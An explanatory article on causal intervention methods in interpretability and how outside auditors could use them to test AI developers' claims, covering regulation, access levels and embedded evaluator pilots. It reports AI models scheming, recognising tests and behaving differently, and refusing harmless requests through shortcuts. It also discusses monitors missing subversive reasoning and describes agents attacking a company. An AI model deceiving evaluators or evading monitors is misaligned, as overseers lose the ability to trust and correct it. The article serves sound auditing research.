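# Causal intervention methods in interpretability and what they can verify about developers' claims

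## What it means to intervene inside a model

In a causal intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on some input, changes a chosen part of its internal computation partway through, and measures how the output differs from that of an ordinary run. If the output changes, that part had some influence on it. Causal intervention methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

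Outside auditors have begun to consider using these research tools to check developer claims. A developer claim is a statement an AI company makes about its model or its own conduct that a law, a policy or the public relies on. For example, a company may claim that its model no longer holds certain dangerous knowledge, or that the model ignores an applicant's sex when it ranks job applications. Such claims concern the model's internal computation as well as the text it produces.

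### From prompt to prediction

A language model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word or part of one, and some models split "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the early work used GPT-2, a family of models from OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers in its small version and 48 in its largest.

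Each layer adds to the vectors it receives. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token i at layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the running vector, a is what the layer's attention heads contribute and m is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) contributes. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components wrote there. This is what makes the architecture convenient for experiments, since the contribution of one attention head is a separate term that a researcher can take out or swap. The picture is slightly idealised. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out in their survey of the field, models also rescale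 the sum at each layer, and the usual analysis treats that rescaling as a simple reweighting of the terms.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then copies a weighted mixture of their content into that position. An MLP transforms the content at each position separately, and often seems to be where the model retrieves facts. In the landmark prompt, the prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "of", which initially contains no information about the Space Needle, so some attention head has to bring the relevant information forward from the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities.

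Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Its activation is the set of numbers it produces while the model processes one input.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain layer encodes which city a landmark is in. An easy test is to train a probe, a small classifier that guesses the city from the layer's activations. To get training data, the researcher feeds the model prompts about many landmarks, saves the activation at the end of each name, and labels it with the right city. If the probe does well on landmarks it has not seen, the activations contain enough information to work out the city.

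A probe can recover information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. The probe is a separate program, and the model may not use the activation the way the probe does. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the technique. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers and has three internal units. Unit A holds the sum of the first two numbers, unit B the sum of all three, and unit C the last number alone. The output equals B, because A and C have a weight of zero. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on A recovers the sum of the first two numbers on every input, but setting A to 100 leaves the output at 6, whereas setting B to 100 changes it to 100.

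A probe can appear to detect a concept that the activations don't contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports experiments in which probes scored above 50 per cent on such activations because they detected another feature that tended to occur with the concept. Their scores rose as this correlation strengthened. A probe for "Seattle" might likewise be responding to American landmarks in general.

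Changing an activation tests more directly than probing whether the model uses the information in it. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation at the end of "Space Needle" with the one the model produces at the end of "Colosseum". If the model now answers "Rome", later layers must have taken the city, or something that leads to the city, from that position. The two methods work well together, since researchers can use a probe to choose where to intervene and then test whether the model uses what the probe found, but the results do not always agree. Belinkov's review covers one study of grammatical agreement in which altering activations with a probe as a guide did change the model's behaviour, and other work which concluded that probes do not always find features the model uses.

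If an intervention changes the output, the altered part of the model influences the output on the prompts tried. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the information because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route. Finding an influence also doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. A researcher who can turn "Seattle" into "Rome" has found a part of the model that affects the answer but does not yet know how the model computes the city.

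### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for measuring this kind of influence come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain them with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug is the input, aspirin is the mediator, and the patient's health is the output. The drug's total effect is how much patients' health changes when they take it. Its direct effect is how much their health would change if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Its indirect effect is how much their health would change if they didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

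In the landmark case the change of input is from "Space Needle" to "Colosseum", and the mediator is some component's activation. The output could be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Seattle". Write x for the original prompt, x′ for the altered one, z(x′) for the activation that the component produces on the altered prompt, and y for the output. Then

indirect effect = y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

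The indirect effect is how far the model's answer moves towards Rome when the prompt is still about the Space Needle but one component is given the value it would have had for the Colosseum. The direct effect is how far the answer moves when the prompt is about the Colosseum but the component is held at its Space Needle value.

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, and the effects of changing single components sum to the effect of changing them together. Language models are not linear, so these sums are only approximations, and Vig and colleagues found both good and very bad ones. When they changed the attention heads of several GPT-2 models one at a time, the summed effects came within about 11 per cent of the effect of changing all the heads at once. For the individual neurons of GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. A neuron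 that appears unimportant when changed alone may therefore matter a great deal when changed with others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that even the indirect effect of a single component contains an interaction effect, which depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In a well-studied GPT-2 example, this interaction hid some components from the measurement and inflated the measured effects of others.

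### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns what drug B would have done to the same patient at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Clinical trials address it by comparing averages across groups. The indirect effect is even harder to estimate, because it describes a patient who skips the drug but takes aspirin as they would have if they had taken the drug. Researchers who estimate it from medical data have to rely on assumptions that the data cannot fully check.

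With a language model, a researcher can run the same sentence twice with the same weights, set any internal value to any number on the second run, and compare the results. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", where nothing relevant is hidden from the experimenter.

The experimenter must choose which value to put in, and that choice determines what the experiment can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre identifies the components that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that handle the language. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a result is evidence only about the kinds of prompt tested. An auditor can control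 each run exactly and still not know whether the runs resemble what the model encounters in use.

### Where the methods came from

Researchers were already altering activations in 2017 and 2018, for instance by forcing neurons on or off in image generators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she". When "man" replaced "nurse", it assigned about 31.5 per cent to "he" and 2.4 per cent to "she". Vig and colleagues then measured how much of such shifts passed through each neuron and each attention head. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them.

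Those experiments measured how much a component matters. To test what a component represents, Geiger and colleagues used the interchange intervention, a procedure that two of them had helped introduce in 2020. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, matches each step to a place in the network, and then swaps activations between inputs to see whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. For example, a network that adds three numbers might compute the sum of the first two along the way. To test this, the researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the intermediate activation with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12, and any other number counts against it. For the landmark prompt, the corresponding hypothesis predicts "Rome" after the swap, so a model that merely stopped answering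 "Seattle" would fail the test.

The main test case in that paper was a set of logic puzzles about whether one sentence follows from another. A model built on BERT, a transformer from Google, solved 88 per cent of them, and its internal structure partly matched the proposed algorithm. An older type of network solved 46 per cent and showed no match.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied the approach to factual recall and called it causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each factual prompt: once normally, once with random noise added to the tokens that name the subject, and once with the same noise but one internal state restored to its normal value. In a trace of the Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues found that, on average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability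 of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, MLP layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

Traces of this kind locate a fact only coarsely, because they usually restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in the Space Needle case. Finding where a model recalls a fact also does not mean that one can reliably control it there, and Barez and colleagues count this gap among the field's open problems.

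The three lines of work have largely merged. Most researchers now say "activation patching" for the general technique of copying activations from one run into another, though the older names are still in use. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because people use it in two senses. A related technique, ablation, removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a meaningful alternative. Both techniques also work on models that don't process language. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched a network that classifies sounds. They copied one early activation from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. This raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the network's answer. Copying the corresponding activation in either of the next two blocks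 also changed the answer, so the experiment did not identify a single responsible location.

### Why auditors are interested

Most checks on AI models examine outputs. An auditor sends prompts, reads the replies and counts the failures. This shows what the model did on those prompts but not why, and the reason affects what it will do on others. For example, two models can give identical answers on a test while one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

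Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request either because it is toxic or because it mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. On a test set where the two occur together, the refusals look the same. The developer's claim that the model "refuses harmful requests" is sound in the first case but misleading in the second, because the model will refuse harmless questions about the group and may accept toxic requests that don't mention it. An auditor can distinguish the two explanations with more test prompts, if they think to write them. They can also intervene by changing the model's internal representation of toxicity while leaving the mention of the group alone, if they can find that representation and change it cleanly.

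A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would then help little. Barez and colleagues consider internal analysis necessary for investigating such suspicions, but warn that it takes substantial resources, is often incomplete and is hard to apply to behaviour that unfolds over a long reply. It also requires white-box access, meaning permission and tools to read and change a model's activations or weights, which public interfaces to commercial models often do not provide.

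## Turning a developer's claim into a question an experiment can answer

Even with white-box access, an auditor can rarely test a developer's claim as worded. For example, companies often say a new model is safer than the last one. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that by this it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. An auditor can check those scores, but no experiment on the model's activations can refute the claim that it is "safer" until someone specifies which behaviour the word covers, on which inputs, and how large a difference counts. A good first step is to ask what would make the claim false.

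### What would make the claim false

Some claims are about the mechanism behind a behaviour. For example, the claim "The model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises that they are harmful" is false if the model refuses because of an alarming word. An auditor can test this by intervening on the model's representation of harm, as in the earlier toxicity example. Intervention methods suit such claims best because they are claims about cause and effect inside the network.

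A developer makes a claim of absence when it denies that something is in the model or has any influence. For example, it may say that its model has no hidden goal, no longer holds certain knowledge, or does not use an applicant's sex. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. If an auditor alters some activations without supplying the answer, and the "removed" knowledge comes back, the model still had it. Confirming the claim is much harder, because an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, and other components may make up for the one the auditor changed. "Does not use" is also a weaker claim than "does not contain". In the small adding network described earlier, unit A contained a sum that had no effect on the output.

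Safeguard claims concern the protections around a model. A company may say that its monitor, a separate program that checks for misbehaviour, reads the same internal signal that drives the misbehaviour. An auditor can remove that signal and see whether the misbehaviour stops. If it continues, the monitor is reading a signal that doesn't drive the misbehaviour. Other safeguard claims depend on how the company runs its systems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) distinguishes the claim that monitors cover every internal deployment from the claim that they would detect a rogue one. Experiments on the model can help test the claim about detection, but an auditor has to check the claim about coverage against the company's systems and records.

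Claims about conduct describe what the company did, such as running certain tests before release or not rewarding subversion in training. No intervention on the finished model can settle these. Suppose two companies end up with identical weights, but only one of them ran the tests. Every patch and ablation will give the same result on both models, so the results can't show which company ran them. A strange finding inside a model may justify asking for the company's records, but it cannot replace them. Training can reward subversion without making the model subversive, and a model can learn to subvert its developers in some other way. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run itself, including intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, and how the developer responded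 to warning signs.

Companies often combine a claim about their testing with a claim about the model in one sentence. "Before release, we confirmed that the model has no hidden goals" includes a claim about when the company did its testing and a claim that the model has no hidden goals. An auditor needs to separate the two, because evidence for one is little help in assessing the other.

### Where developers make these claims

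The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report describes how the company assessed and reduced those risks and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is a useful starting point for an auditor. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to demand information, access to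 models or a recall was to begin a year later.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of "frontier models" to make some claims and prohibits some false ones. Frontier models are those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These summaries can appear in a system card, the long document that companies usually release with a model.

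The law forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not misstate whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An experiment that refutes a claim would therefore not be enough to prove a violation, because what the company knew when it made the claim would also matter. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers.

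The ban is also narrow, because a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The ban would not cover a false claim that a model ignores applicants' sex. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI either.

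New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is named for the idea behind SB 53, that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Courts may soon examine some of these claims too. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announces a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These allegations are mostly about conduct, so experiments on the models' activations could do little to test them.

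Developers also make claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how to build a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind made such a case for its Gemini models in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, arguing that a model that fails tests of stealth and situational awareness very likely could not scheme successfully. This is a claim that the model lacks an ability, so it depends on the tests having drawn out the model's full ability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify assumptions like this one, though they think nobody can currently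 justify many of them well.

Some system cards now include evidence from inside the model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring that would require suppressing the recognition and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it.

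Proposals for better reporting would make claims easier to test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask companies that report tests of chemical and biological capabilities to state the conditions that would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every evaluation report specify the claim under test, whether it concerns a model's capabilities, its safeguards or its comparison with other models. But OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or a model's inclinations, which are often the claims for which an auditor would most want to look inside the model.

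### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research has tried to be more specific about them. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators who work inside AI companies should set out to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims. On 1 October 2026 it followed this with *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, which lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. An intervention could bear on two of them, and only in part:

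1. Training did not reward subversion. An intervention cannot test this, because the evidence is in the training records.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial testing suggest that the model is not inclined to subversion. An intervention could help here. An auditor could suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and run the evaluations again. If subversion became more common, the original results would be much less reassuring.
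3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally. An intervention cannot test this either. It can show what the model would do under certain conditions, but only logs can show what it did.
4. Anyone monitoring the model would detect subversive reasoning. An intervention could test part of this, by checking whether the model's written reasoning, or the signal a monitor reads, changes along with the computation that produces the subversive act. It could not show whether anyone was watching.

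In November 2026, Apollo announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining these four areas. They will work inside the company partly because, as Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

### Estimands and rival explanations

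When a claim concerns the model's internal workings, the auditor still has to make it exact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often draw conclusions that would need a different kind of experiment from the one they ran. They want anyone making a causal claim about a model to start by naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. An auditor would name an estimand by asking "How far does the refusal rate fall on these 500 prompts when we replace the activation at layer 15 with its average?", but not by asking "Is this the honesty feature?"

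That question also specifies the intervention. Joshi and colleagues ask for the whole class of interventions a claim covers, because the result can depend on which value the researcher puts in, as it did with the Colosseum prompts.

Last, they ask for the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the experiment cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetic. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if every cheerful text in an experiment is about holidays and every gloomy one about taxes, the researcher cannot know whether a component responds to mood or topic. An auditor who lists such rival explanations beforehand can often add a prompt that separates them.

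Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their main example. They warn that a change that makes a model refuse in tests may not make it refuse under new kinds of attack. They also ask which change would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request, a narrower question whose answer applies only to that request. They regard most claims of this sort as unverifiable without controlled data, although an auditor who has the weights can at least rerun the request with a proposed change.

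### An invented example: the sponsor's name

The company, the brands and the numbers in this example are fictional. A company runs a shopping assistant and claims that "a sponsor's name does not affect the assistant's product advice".

The auditor writes 400 pairs of prompts across eight product categories. Each prompt describes one product from Norvane and one from Dorrick, with the same price, features and rating, and asks which brand is the better buy. One prompt in each pair opens with "Our sponsor is Norvane", and the other opens with "Our sponsor is Pellworth", an insurance firm that makes none of the products. The two prompts are otherwise identical, and each brand comes first in half of the pairs.

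The metric is the logit difference, the model's score for "Norvane" minus its score for "Dorrick" just before it answers. The auditor and the company agree in advance to ignore average shifts smaller than 0.2. If both answers were equally likely at first, an increase of 0.2 would raise the chance of "Norvane" over "Dorrick" from 50 to about 55 per cent.

The word "affect" could mean two things, so the auditor defines two estimands. The total effect is the average shift in the metric when the Norvane line replaces the Pellworth line, which the auditor can measure without access to the model's internals. The indirect effect is the average shift when the prompt still names Pellworth but one component receives the activation it had in the Norvane run. It measures whether that component passes on a preference for the sponsor. The auditor used a separate set of prompts to pick the component, which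 is the combined output of the attention heads in layers 18 to 24 at the last token.

The published claim fails if the whole 95 per cent interval for the total effect lies above 0.2 or below −0.2. A stronger version of the claim, that the assistant takes no account of its sponsor, fails if the indirect effect meets the same condition. If an interval includes 0.2 or −0.2, the result is inconclusive and the auditor would need more prompts.

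The auditor also patches the same component from three control prompts. The first names a different, unrelated sponsor, to show how much any change of name disturbs the answer. The second reads "Our neighbour is Norvane", to check whether the model favours a name because it has seen it twice. The third tells the assistant to favour its sponsor, Norvane. If even patching from this prompt had no effect, the test would be too insensitive for a null result to be informative.

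| Measurement | Average shift towards Norvane (logits) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt's sponsor from Pellworth to Norvane | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Patch from "Our sponsor is Norvane" | 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| Patch from a different unrelated sponsor | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Patch from "Our neighbour is Norvane" | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Patch from an instruction to favour the sponsor | 1.60 | 1.48 to 1.72 |

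Naming Norvane as the sponsor moved the advice by only 0.03 on these prompts, which is consistent with the published claim. A shift of 0.31, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.38, would have refuted it. The stronger version fails, because the component pushes the answer towards the sponsor's product by 0.46, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 61 per cent. Seeing the name twice seems to explain only about a quarter of that shift.

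Other parts of the model apparently offset this push in ordinary use. They may not do so in longer conversations or in other languages, so the auditor should test those next. The auditor should not report 0.46 as the bias that customers experience, because the patched run combines activations that no ordinary prompt would produce together. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the component responds to any business tie, not only to sponsorship. Another control, such as "Our supplier is Norvane", could test this.

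The same approach works for other claims about a model's internals, although the intervention and the refuting result depend on the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Example | Suitable intervention | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The model refuses because it recognises harm | Replace the representation of harm with its value from a harmless prompt | The model refuses just as often, and checks confirm that no other copy of the representation remains |
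| Absence of a goal | The model has no hidden goal | Strengthen or suppress directions that might represent one | The model consistently pursues an undisclosed goal, and equally large changes in random directions do not have this effect |
| Absence of knowledge | Training removed the knowledge | Alter activations without supplying the answers | The model answers correctly far more often than a model that never learned the material |
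| Absence of use | The model ignores an applicant's sex | Swap the representation of sex between matched applications | The ranking shifts by more than the agreed margin, and control swaps do not shift it |
| Safeguard | The monitor reads the signal that drives the misbehaviour | Remove that signal | The misbehaviour continues while the monitor's score falls |
| Conduct | The company tested the model before release | None | Dated records show that the tests came later or never took place |

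## Getting access, and knowing that it is the right model

The auditor of the hypothetical shopping assistant had to save an activation from one run and write it into another, which paying customers of a commercial model usually cannot do. The auditor also had to assume that the model on the test machine was the one shoppers use.

### What each experiment requires

| What the auditor must be able to do | Experiments that depend on it |
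|---|---|
| Read activations | Training probes, and saving values to patch in later |
| Write activations | Patching, ablation, and steering, which adds or subtracts a direction that stands for a concept |
| Compute gradients | Estimating the effects of many patches at once, and searching for inputs that make the model fail |
| Fine-tune the model | Checking whether a little retraining brings back "removed" knowledge |
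| Run earlier checkpoints | Finding out when in training a behaviour appeared |
| Use the developer's prompts and feature dictionaries | Repeating the developer's own experiments |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so an auditor can estimate the effects of thousands of patches with little compute and then run only the most promising ones. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend this shortcut, called attribution patching, for repeated debugging during an evaluation.

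A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. A feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers extracted from a model's activations, each of which seems to stand for a concept. An auditor without the developer's dictionary can train another, but that takes a lot of computation and may produce different features. If the auditor's results then differed from the developer's, the auditor would find it hard to tell whether the claim was wrong or the two had altered different features.

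Evaluators usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define black-box access as sending queries and seeing outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or token probabilities. White-box access adds full activations, gradients and fine-tuning.

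An auditor can't tell from these labels whether patching is possible. An interface that returns activations but doesn't let the auditor change them counts as grey-box, and it allows only probing. But Tlaie and Farrell also class steering and some kinds of patching as grey-box techniques. Asking for a specific operation, such as overwriting the output of any attention head at any token, is safer.

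### How much access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on queries alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors with white-box access can search for failures using gradients, study parts of a model separately, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

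Black-box access can still reveal a good deal. Charnock and colleagues note that it lets evaluators find dangerous capabilities before release, especially if the developer switches off its filters and supplies a version of the model that does not refuse requests. But they think deeper access would reduce the number of dangerous capabilities that evaluators miss. They combine access to the model with information about it to define three levels:

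- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results.

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term in detail. The Code refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, most of the experiments in the table go beyond the current state of the art.

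Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written in May with the research institute AVERI, calls for more access. It argues that evaluators should at least have access to the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Its main reason is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested, which may never show in its chain of thought.

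Apollo also wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own staff. Anthropic has suppressed internal signs of evaluation awareness in its models and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An outsider who can only send prompts can't repeat that experiment. Apollo therefore wants companies that steer their models this way to give outside evaluators a "steerable endpoint", an interface that lets them do the same. The Code already lists activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

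Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from such a rule, but its argument about parity doesn't depend on that. If a developer's claim is based on an intervention, nobody can check it properly without being able to repeat the intervention. But more access doesn't guarantee better evidence, because an auditor can still run the wrong experiment.

### What outside evaluators have had

Apollo Research says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run prepared tests but leaves little time to find a relevant component, design controls for it and investigate a surprising result.

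In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, soon set out what would make such work credible. It has five conditions:

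1. Evaluators are independent. The company does not own them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
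4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

#### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may examine the company's models, safety practices and handling of risk, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

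METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The architecture category could affect reports of causal experiments, because naming the layers and attention heads behind a behaviour reveals something about the model's design.

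Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on METR's word.

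#### OpenAI and its four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Most details of the terms come from the assessors' announcements and from the scopes quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

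For the first stage of Apollo's four-month study of subversion, OpenAI is providing selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and information from its monitors. Apollo will also get "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which may or may not let it edit activations. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

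METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from relevant checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

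Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour after training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tools. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, but its full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

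Goodfire's work deals most directly with model internals. The company will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to monitor training runs, find faults and study alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could well improve the models, but it would not let the public independently check a particular claim unless Goodfire published the experiment along with its failures.

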